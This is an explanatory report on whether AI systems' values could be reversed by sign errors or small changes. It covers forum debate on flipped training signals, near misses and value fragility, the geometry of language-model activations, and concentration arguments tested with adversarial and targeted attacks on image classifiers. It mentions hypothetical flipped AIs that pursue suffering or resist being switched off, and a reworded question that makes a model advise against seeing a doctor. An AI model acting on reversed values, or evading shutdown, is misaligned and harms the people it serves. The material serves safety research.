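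Many sign errors would also do something other than reverse the goal. On a forum that ranks comments by score, a bug that reverses the sorting order would be a flip, because the worst-rated comments would appear first. A bug that makes each upvote lower a comment's score would instead make the ranking useless, because comments that nobody has voted on would appear first. Similarly, some AI systems receive a bonus during training for trying new strategies. Reversing that bonus would discourage exploration, and the system might never learn much.

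Other participants argue that developers would notice a system trained from the start on the wrong sign, because it would behave badly while it was still too weak to hide it or to prevent anyone from switching it off. One participant put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and avoided a lower figure only out of caution about very small probabilities. Another replied that a local sign error could control an AI only if the process had no checks at all, and that many interlocking systems are more likely than one network in charge of everything.

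How much this helps depends on when the error occurs. Anirandis, who started the debate, came to think that developers would probably catch an obvious sign error before release, and became more worried about errors after it. For example, a programmer might change the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating the programs that read it. An AI that was still learning from that database could then start working against its own target. It would already be capable by then, so the argument that a flipped system would still be weak when it first misbehaved would not apply. Developers would need to keep checking for errors after release.

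A different reply concerns AI modeled on the human brain. Suppose its motivation consists of 100,000 stored concepts, each labeled with how rewarding it is, and each round of feedback changes only one or two labels. Even if the feedback suddenly had the wrong sign, a complete reversal would take at least 50,000 rounds. For much of that time the AI's motivations would conflict, and designers could program it to stop and alert them whenever that happened.

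Separate storage makes a sudden flip less likely when the error affects the feedback. It wouldn't help if the planning system multiplied every mark by a common factor, because flipping the sign of that factor would reverse the effect of all 100,000 marks at once without changing the stored marks. Even a gradual reversal could be fast. At ten rounds per second and one mark per round, it could finish in under three hours. Protection would then depend on the automatic alarm, since the developers might be asleep.

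### Near misses and fragile values

Tomasik uses "near miss" for an AI whose values are almost right but slightly wrong, with disastrous results. The term covers two very different cases. In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values but minimizes them because of a sign error. This is a true value flip. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it creates vast numbers of minds that suffer from something like depression or schizophrenia. This AI doesn't aim at suffering, so Tomasik expects it to cause far less suffering than the first would with the same resources. An early forum draft, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, claims that the true monsters are found close to friendly AI. Its examples are also distorted versions of a good goal, such as an AI that makes a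 virus to keep people intensely happy until they die.

The risk from near misses alone is close to zero when nobody tries to give an AI human values, zero when the attempt succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this with the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of both 0% and 100%. He doesn't conclude that alignment research is harmful, because the curve leaves out all other risks and the benefits of success.

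The harm from a true flip also depends on how much worse the world could get. A future without a paperclip-maximizing AI would contain few paperclips anyway, so flipping the AI to minimize them would remove very little. But there could be vastly more suffering than there is now. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. If so, an AI built to eliminate suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a flipped one would produce the maximum. A flip probability above one in a million would then make the AI increase suffering on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, but it shows that equally likely flips can differ enormously in expected harm.

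Value fragility is the separate claim that if an AI with slightly different values from ours optimized the world very intensely, the result would be worth little to us. This could happen without a sign error. Suppose an AI shares nine of our ten equally weighted values and is indifferent to the tenth, so its value vector has a cosine of 0.95 with ours. The vectors don't determine how much the future is worth to us, because that also depends on how the values combine. If its worth is the sum of how well it satisfies each value, the AI can still achieve 90% of the maximum. If its worth is the product, and the AI gives the other nine values everything that the tenth requires, the future is worth nothing to us.

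The AI in this example causes a total loss without opposing any of our values. Milder optimization might not cause the loss, because the AI would have less reason to completely sacrifice the value it ignores. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of honesty might behave much like an honest one in ordinary situations and differ only when it pushed that idea to extremes.

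## How vectors in trained models are distributed

If every direction is equally likely, two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost never point in nearly opposite directions. Activations in trained language models don't meet this condition. They usually share a large common component, which pushes their cosine similarities up toward 1. Subtracting that component often leaves vectors that vary mostly along a few directions, and strongly negative cosines are then no longer rare.

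### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over directions. Researchers usually measure it as the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, which is about 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors point the same way. Kawin Ethayarajh defined it this way in 2019 and found that the language models of the time were highly anisotropic. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vectors for any two words pointed in almost the same direction. If activations filled only a narrow cone, no two activations would point in nearly opposite directions.

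Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure how much each coordinate contributed. They used 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and tested GPT-2 and three other models with 768 coordinates each. In every model, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the mean cosine. The static word embeddings word2vec and GloVe had no dominant coordinate, and their mean cosines were only 0.13 and 0.10.

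Rogue dimensions affect a model's predictions much less than they affect cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and found that the ones that dominated the cosine did not dominate the changes in predicted words. Yet when they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Standardizing the activations, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity. A mean cosine of 0.9 is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts are crowded together.

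### How a shared mean raises cosines

Suppose each activation is the sum of a mean *m*, the same for every token, and a deviation *z* that averages to zero. The dot product of two random activations then averages |*m*|², because the deviations cancel out. The squared length of an activation averages |*m*|² + *S*, where *S* is the average squared length of a deviation. A typical cosine is therefore about

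|*m*|² / (|*m*|² + *S*).

If the mean vector is as long as a typical deviation from it, the mean cosine between vectors is 0.5. If it is ten times as long, the mean cosine is 0.99. In XLNet's last layer, the largest rogue dimension averages 180. The other 767 coordinates average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so their combined length is about 21. One coordinate fixed at 180 would be enough to produce a mean cosine of about 0.99.

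Centering means subtracting the mean activation, *m*, from every activation. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. So activations in a narrow cone can deviate from their mean in exactly opposite directions.

For value flips, the centered picture is usually more relevant. A readout along a fixed direction *w* gives *w*·*m* + *w*·*z*. The first term is the same for every input, so only the deviation *z* can distinguish careful advice from careless advice. The natural opposite of *m* + *z* is then *m* − *z*, which deviates from the mean in the opposite direction. Negating the whole activation would also reverse the mean *m*. If the mean is ten times as long as the deviation, the negated activation is about ten times as far from the original as *m* − *z* is, and far from anything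 the model normally computes.

Centering removes the common shift, but the centered vectors can still vary more in some directions than in others. Researchers measure this with principal components. The first is the direction along which the centered vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) counts how many components are needed to cover most of the variance in each of 21 models, using the same sentences in ten languages. The table shows six of the models, each at the layer where the languages overlapped most.

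| Model | Coordinates | Mean cosine | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 2 or fewer | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,015 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2,144 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |

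OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of coordinates and the same mean cosine, but one needs 3,477 components and the other at most two. The mean cosine mostly reflects the shared mean, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many directions the deviations from that mean are spread across.

### Measurements of effective dimension

The participation ratio defined earlier, *D* = (Σλ)² / Σλ², summarizes the variances λ along the principal components as a single effective dimension. For Qwen3-8B it is at most about 2.1 in the layer described above, since two components hold 98% of the variance. Other studies use an entropy-based effective rank, which gives more weight to small components, or count the components needed to cover a given share of the variance. These measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example, where one direction out of 4,096 holds half the variance and the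 rest share the other half equally, the participation ratio is about 4, the entropy-based rank is 128, and it takes 3,933 components to cover 98% of the variance. Only the participation ratio gives the spread of cosines directly.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured participation ratios in small GPT-2-type models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer.

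Larger models do not necessarily use more directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion weights. Guda removed the direction of the token that the model was about to predict, then measured how activations differed from prompt to prompt. When the prompts called for a simple one-token answer, the directions with the most variance had an effective dimension below 10, and this did not grow with the width of the residual stream. However, effective dimension depends on the texts as well as the model, and activations vary less across a narrow set of prompts, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary text.

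How spread out the vectors are also depends on the layer and the stage of training. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that in eight models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the effective rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then leveled off. In about the last fifth, updates were strong but confined to few directions, and the rank became more concentrated. In Oskin's small models, by contrast, the last layer was the most spread out.

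Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the entropy-based rank through training in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again while the models kept improving at long-context tasks. In one 8-billion-parameter model, further training on example answers and on human preferences raised the rank, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. So two versions of the same model may need different baselines for judging whether a cosine is unusual.

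Fine-tuning can change the rank drastically. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on time series, such as sensor readings, lowered its effective rank on ordinary text from about 165 to about 25. The model also became much worse at predicting text. In this report's terms, that was a loss of ability, with no sign of a reversal.

In some models, one or two components dominate because a few values are enormous. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares models in which one or two components cover 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers with models that need hundreds at every depth. Activations reach 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is in the first group, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, which is in the second. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the huge values occur on the token that marks the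 start of a text and are the main cause of the concentration in the middle layers. A participation ratio near 1 may therefore reflect that one token more than the rest of the text.

Researchers still disagree about why anisotropy arises and whether it is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed causes, including how rare words influence training and the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. It also cites evidence that a perfectly even spread is not always compatible with clustered data, and a useful model may need clusters. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models that Holmström and colleagues measured, but they were also the best at applying English training to other languages.

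### How often near-opposite vectors occur

Suppose centered activations are Gaussian, with variances λ along the principal components. The dot product of two independent activations is a sum of one product per component, each with mean 0 and variance λ², so the sum has a standard deviation of √(Σλ²). The squared length of each vector is about Σλ, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about √(Σλ²) / Σλ, which is the 1/√*D* given earlier.

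If vectors have 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of 20, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.016 for an effective dimension of 4,096. The probability of a cosine below −0.5, meaning that one vector is within 60° of the other's opposite, is about 1% instead of less than 1 in 10^256. The table lists the figures for other dimensions, assuming that the variance is divided equally among *D* directions.

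| Effective dimension | Standard deviation of the cosine | Probability of a cosine below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | less than 1 in 10^256 |
| 70 | 0.12 | about 5 in a million |
| 20 | 0.22 | about 1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | about 6% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |

Given the participation ratios from Oskin's small models, near-opposite pairs would make up about 6% of all pairs in the middle of the network and a few per million at the end.

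These figures apply when both vectors vary the way activations do, but not to noise that is equally strong in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, such noise has a typical cosine of only 1/64 with any fixed direction, however unevenly the activations are spread, so the reassuring argument about random changes still holds for it.

Unlike evenly spread noise, many changes of interest are larger along some directions than others. Swapping one activation for another shifts it by the difference between the two, which varies most along the same directions as the activations themselves. Training updates are also uneven. Bernas and colleagues estimated important directions from the activations of several models during training, and found that the training gradients were unusually concentrated along those directions.

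The correction also matters when comparing concept directions. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations for two groups of texts, say careful and careless advice, and subtract one average from the other. If the texts were grouped at random, the resulting directions would be meaningless but would still have the same effective dimension as the activations. With an effective dimension of 20, a third of pairs of these meaningless directions would have a cosine of −0.1 or lower, which would be almost impossible with 4,096 evenly used dimensions. Shuffling the texts between the groups many times shows which cosines arise by chance. Oskin takes similar precautions in his measurements because angles near 90° are easy to overinterpret in high dimensions.

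The Gaussian assumption can fail badly when a few tokens have enormous values. Suppose ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, but one token in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in one particular coordinate. That coordinate then accounts for 94% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 1.1. Under the Gaussian assumption, a ratio this low would suggest that nearly opposite vectors are very common. But only about one pair in 500 includes such a token, and for the other pairs the standard deviation of the cosine is still about 1/64.

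Averages behave differently because a random group of 1,000 tokens contains about one of the huge values, which outweighs everything else in the group's average. If we computed concept directions from pairs of such groups, about a quarter of all pairs of directions would have a cosine below −0.8, just because some groups happened to contain more of the tokens with huge values. Someone who overlooked this could easily mistake a sampling effect for a pair of opposite concepts.

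### Word vectors that behave like Gaussian ones

Some trained vectors follow the high-dimensional theory quite well. *Word Representations Concentrate and This is Good News!* (Couillet, Cinar and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 1,100 messages from two online newsgroups, one about Christianity and one listing items for sale. Each message was represented as a weighted average of the static embeddings of its words, in 300 dimensions, and the results were centered. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all pairs of points are about the same distance apart. The distances between messages likewise formed a single peak that closely matched the one for Gaussian vectors, even though the messages came from two very different topics. Older representations based on word counts did not match the Gaussian pattern.

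As a further test, Couillet and colleagues used Gaussian theory to predict how accurately a standard classifier would separate two topics from a question-and-answer site. The predictions were very accurate for most settings of the classifier but clearly wrong for one range of settings.

This result is compatible with strong anisotropy, because the Gaussian vectors in the comparison had the same covariance as the real ones and so were just as anisotropic. The paper's formula for the spread of distances implies that the standard deviation is about 1/√(2*D*) of the typical distance, where *D* is the participation ratio. The distances would vary by about 4% if *D* were 300, and by about 16% if it were 20.

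Couillet and colleagues stress that a vector can behave like a Gaussian vector in some respects without being Gaussian. For instance, individual pairwise distances hardly distinguished the two newsgroups, but a method that combined all the distances separated them well. Learned structure can therefore be present even when every pairwise measurement looks random. They did not test language model activations, and they found a weaker fit for text than earlier work had found for images.

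### Concepts in low-variance directions

A model whose activations have a low effective dimension can still store many concepts, because a concept can matter a great deal while adding little to the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from an activation which of ten languages a sentence was in. In the layers where two components held 98% of the variance, a classifier that used only those two did no better than chance, while one that used only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time.

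Li and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-2-7B on multiple-choice science questions before and after deleting directions. It answered 97% correctly before any were deleted and 15.5% when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. Guda likewise found that the low-variance directions were necessary at every step of generating text. In Oskin's models, a change to the training method cut the average effective dimension of the earlier layers from about 25 to 14 without a visible effect on three standard benchmarks.

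Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, make the stronger claim that concept directions overlap less with high-variance directions than random directions do. They studied 27 word-level contrasts, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense, in 17 models. Each token in a model's vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the dot products of these vectors with the final activation determine the next word. They ranked directions by the variance of these vectors along them. On average, the top directions had to cover 93% of the variance to account for half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for a random direction.

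These are averages, and the models differ widely. The gap disappears in two Llama models and reverses in OLMoE. Subtracting one word's activation from another's also cancels whatever the two share, which could by itself remove high-variance parts. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues also obtained concept directions from sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers. These again lay mostly in low-variance directions, but so do random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, classifier and random directions scored almost the same on a measure of avoidance, at −0.185 and −0.175 respectively. When Acharya and colleagues took differences between unembedding vectors instead, the concepts were concentrated in high-variance directions.

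The evidence that concepts actively avoid high-variance directions is mixed. If 20 directions out of 4,096 held nearly all the variance, a direction chosen at random would have only about 0.5% of its squared length in those 20, so a concept could lie almost entirely in low-variance directions by chance.

In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) instead interpret the low-variance directions as mostly noise. Across 18 models, a compression measure that gives these directions great weight correlated at 0.45 with the models' abilities, while a version that weighted each direction by its variance correlated at 0.92. This is good evidence that the low-variance directions are a poor guide to a model's ability, but weak evidence that they contain no information, since classifiers can identify a sentence's language from them almost perfectly.

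When a concept accounts for little of the variance in a model's activations, a small change to an activation can reverse its value. Suppose the concept varies along a single direction that holds 0.1% of the variance. The activation's component in that direction is then typically about 3% as long as its whole deviation from the mean, so reversing the component takes a change about 6% as long as that deviation. If the direction held half the variance, the change would have to be 1.4 times as long as the deviation. Whether the model's behavior also reverses depends on how later layers respond to such a small change.

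### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Two vectors can have a cosine of −1 that chance can't explain and still not represent opposite concepts. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, described earlier, rarely active features often formed antipodal pairs, which share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The networks were trained only to compress the features into fewer numbers and then recover them, without any information about what the features meant.

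Storing two features in opposite directions is useful in networks that replace negative readings with 0. Suppose one feature stands for French text and the other for Python code. French at strength 0.8 gives a reading of −0.8 for Python, which the network replaces with 0, so the French causes no error.

Suppose the network had instead stored the two features in a plane with an angle of 60° between them. French at strength 0.8 would then produce a false reading of 0.4 for Python. This reading would reach the output because the network sets only negative readings to 0. Opposite directions produce negative false readings, so in this respect they interfere less than many directions that are closer together.

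Storing two features in opposite directions fails only when both are active, so it causes the least error for features that rarely occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that usually excluded each other, the networks tended to place them in opposite directions. The networks placed features that tended to occur together at right angles when there were enough dimensions.

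True opposites often exclude each other too. A review that praises a film throughout does not also condemn it throughout, so a network might store praise and condemnation as an antipodal pair for the same reason as French and Python. The angle alone can't show whether two features have opposite meanings or merely rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues' networks were also tiny and had artificial features, so they show that antipodal pairs can be efficient, but not how common they are in language models.

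If a language model stored careful advice in the direction opposite an unrelated feature, subtracting the careful component twice would activate that feature instead of making the model careless. For example, if the unrelated feature were Python code, the model might respond to a request for medical advice with a few lines of Python.

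## Tests of the concentration argument on image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and outputs a label. A slight, carefully chosen change to the picture often makes the label wrong. One proposed explanation is concentration of measure. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, nearly every picture in a high-dimensional space lies close to one that gets a different label. Researchers have checked these assumptions against real images and found that concentration explains little of classifiers' vulnerability to these changes.

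### Adversarial examples

Under Shafahi and colleagues' definition, an image *x* from some class has an adversarial example if another image within a distance ε of it gets a different label. This definition makes sense only if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, which is usually but not always true.

Attackers find such images by computing how the classifier's error depends on each pixel and adjusting the pixels to increase it. As the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, training does the same calculation for each weight, but adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A 64 × 64 color image consists of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel, so by the √*d* rule for aimed steps, a well-aimed change can move the classifier's score about 111 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

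### The bound and how it becomes empty

Shafahi and colleagues scale every number in an image to lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in a cube with *n* dimensions. They consider a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. For a random image from this class, the probability that the classifier already mislabels it, or that it has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance ε, is at least

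1 − *U* exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The factor exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is the largest share of the cube that can lie inside the class's region and more than ε from its boundary, whatever the region's shape. The theorem multiplies this share by *U*, the peak density of the class relative to an even spread. The published statement of the theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.

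If the class is evenly spread, *U* is 1, and more than 99% of its images are mislabeled or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. This distance is tiny compared with the typical distance between two random points of the cube, which is about 45 in 12,288 dimensions. Spread evenly, a change of length 1 shifts each color value by about 2.3 of 255 brightness levels. The bound doesn't depend on *n*, so with more pixels, the same total distance means a smaller change to each.

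Images from a class spread evenly over the cube would look like television static, and real classes occupy a much smaller volume. If a class fits into a fraction *v* of the cube, *U* is at least 1/*v*. In 12,288 dimensions, a box with sides half as long as the cube's has a volume of 2^−12,288. If a class fits into that box, the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 52. This is longer than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, so the theorem guarantees nothing about small changes.

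Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that, with the best possible classifier, the change per pixel needed to fool it stays the same after enlargement. Ordinary classifiers nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which must be due to how they were trained. Digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were also much harder to attack than the photographs of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 dataset, even though the photographs have slightly fewer dimensions (3,072). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the greater variety of the photographs.

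### Measuring concentration in real images

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary images. These images make up its error region, and an attacker can succeed on any image close enough to it. The number of such images depends on the region's shape, but concentration sets a minimum that holds for every shape.

To estimate this minimum, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for error regions with as few images nearby as possible (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019). They covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.94% of the test images. Only 18.13% of the test images were either in that region or could be moved into it by an attacker who shifted each color value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

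They then compared such regions with an adversarially trained classifier, which developers had attacked during training and taught the correct labels for the altered images. The classifier mislabeled 12.70% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 52.96% under attack. A region with a slightly higher ordinary error, 14.22%, grew to only 29.21%. Concentration therefore can't account for at least 24 of the 53 percentage points. On the handwritten digits, the gap was small: 8.28% for the region and 10.70% for the classifier. But when they measured changes by straight-line distance, the best region for the digits had an error of 2.12%, while attacks on a robust classifier succeeded 20% of the time.

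The true minimum could be even lower, because the search might have missed a better shape. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a better shape by using flat boundaries. They raised the estimated share of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier could get right under attack from about 82% to above 93%.

Uneven variance helps explain why regions with flat boundaries grow so slowly. Prescott and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian cloud and straight-line distance, the slowest-growing region lies behind a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variance. If the standard deviation in that direction is σ and ε is a tenth of σ, such a region grows from 5% of the points to only 6.1%. Adding thousands of low-variance directions would not change this figure.

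These results show that concentration permits robust classifiers, but nobody has built one that reaches the limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a classifier that labeled 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, the best result at the time. If ordinary error rates are similar, concentration explains at most about 7 of the remaining 26 percentage points. They also predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with larger models and datasets. In a small study, people also labeled about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label, so some apparent errors are reasonable answers to a changed image.

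### Localized classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the image space. If a classifier's error rate is at most δ when an attacker can move each image by up to ε, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability inside a volume of at most *C* exp(−*n*ε). Here *n* is the dimension of the image space and *C* is the volume of the region that gets this class's label.

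Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies just below its surface. In a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points at least 0.1 below the surface fill less than one part in 10^140 of the volume. For most of a class to be safely inside its region, that portion of the class must fit into a similarly tiny part of the region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized.

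Localization isn't sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same tiny volume. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the classes are also well separated. In one of their examples, the first class surrounds a point *P* on a high-dimensional sphere, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly, so nearly all of it is about 90° from *P*. A flat boundary separates the two. A step of 0.01 radians can carry only a tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second, however many dimensions there are. The density of the first class is infinite at *P*, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here.

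Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are localized. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, photographs of 30 dishes, and pictures made by ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the principal components, and measured

λ = −ln(volume) / *n*.

The typical side of the box, measured by the geometric mean, is then exp(−λ). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32 × 32 images to 2.91 for 96 × 96 images, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets also became more localized at higher resolution.

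The bound is informative about changes with a mean squared size of γ per color value only if λ is below roughly πγ. Successful attacks typically had a γ of 10⁻⁴ or less, which would require a λ below about 0.0003. The lowest λ for any class was 0.66. The boxes are probably too small, because each held about 30,000 images, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at the highest resolution, and those images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of far fewer originals. But even a large correction would not be enough, because the bound requires a typical side longer than 0.999.

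### Larger images are easier to fool

When data are localized, the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable no longer applies, but that doesn't prove classifiers are safe. It is hard to check whether the classes are separated well enough, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked real classifiers. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, to vary the number of dimensions but not the content. They trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defenses such as adversarial training, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make each network misclassify it.

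The table shows the size of the change that was enough to fool the most robust classifier on 90% of the images it had labeled correctly. The sizes were converted from the reported mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Typical change per color value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per color value, 400 × 400 | Straight-line distance, 64 × 64 | Straight-line distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels of 255 | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
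| Dishes | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

At the higher resolution, a smaller change to each color value was enough to fool the classifier on all three datasets, but the total distance between the original and altered images went up. Whether classifiers are easier to fool on larger images therefore depends on how the change is measured. The theorem uses total distance, but the change per color value is closer to what a viewer would notice.

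If the classes were evenly spread, the total distance would stay constant under the theorem, and the change per color value would shrink by a factor of about 6 from the smallest images to the largest. For the enlarged digits, the best achievable robustness per pixel does not change. The measured factors fall between these two cases, from 2.4 for the dishes to 4.7 for the image generators.

A classifier for larger images also doesn't have to be easier to fool. It could shrink a 256 × 256 image to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of pixels, then label the small version. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change per color value as fooling one trained on the small images. It would lose whatever accuracy comes from fine detail. The classifiers in the experiment used that detail, and some of it seems to have made them easier to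 fool.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes evidence for this explanation from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a model only on altered images with the wrong labels, such as pictures of birds altered so that another classifier would classify them as bicycles, then labeled "bicycle". The model still performed well on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the label, even though people don't notice them. The change per color value also shrank most for the image generators, where classifiers probably have to rely on faint traces.

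Network architecture may also contribute. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the trend comes from the data, the geometry or the networks. The textbook-style account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that concentration alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

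### Choosing the destination

Most of these attacks count as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label. A value flip requires a particular outcome, so it is more like a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the new label in advance.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. Suppose the target label covers a fraction *V* of the cube. Choosing a target then adds only the distance needed to expand that label's region to half the cube, as with the set that filled a millionth of the sphere. This extra distance is at most √(ln(1/*V*)/π), or about 0.9 if *V* is one fifteenth and 2.1 if it is one millionth. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the extra distance shrinks toward zero relative to the size of the cube as the number of dimensions grows.

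The proof assumes that *V* stays above a fixed minimum as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because with *m* labels, the average region has a volume of 1/*m*. But some regions could be far smaller than average, since nearly all of the cube looks like static and a classifier could give almost all of that static a single label. If the volume of the target region halved with each added dimension, the extra distance would be about 52 for a 64 × 64 image, and the guarantee would be useless. The proof also assumes that the peak density of each class stays bounded, which conflicts with the localization the same researchers measured.

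The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The table shows the distance an attacker had to move an image to reach a chosen label, divided by the distance needed to reach any wrong label.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Dishes | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
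| Image generators | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Even the hardest target took only about two and a half times the distance, and every combination of original and target label was reachable in practice. The relative distance fell as resolution increased for the seeds and dishes, but not for the image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the changes for the generators were so small that the ratios became unreliable.

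### From labels to values

Targeted attacks confirm in practice that a model's resistance to random changes is weak evidence that it would resist chosen ones.

However, a label change is a much smaller change than a value flip. The attacker alters one picture without changing the classifier's weights, so the classifier might label this pumpkin seed a gourd seed but would still recognize others. The equivalent for a language model would be a strangely worded question about a child's seizure that makes the model advise against seeing a doctor, while the next parent still gets sound advice. A value flip would change the advice to every such parent.

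Attacks on image classifiers also differ from value flips in their targets. Developers train a classifier to use every label, so the target of an attack is always an output that the classifier readily produces. Nobody knows how much of a language model's activation or weight space corresponds to competently pursuing the opposite of its values, or whether a given model has such a region at all. The ease of targeted attacks on images can't settle either question.

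Adversarial errors could still matter for alignment if an AI uses a learned function to choose its actions. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a function that scores how good an action looks. The function may be accurate for nearly all ordinary actions, but an AI that searches an enormous number of unusual ones for the highest score will tend to find its mistakes, even if no one intends an attack. The highest-scoring action would probably neglect what people value, so the result would be a loss of value rather than a value flip.

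Ordinary testing may not reveal such mistakes. The post describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same center, one with 1.3 times the radius of the other. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid that crossed both spheres in places, so it mislabeled some points on each.

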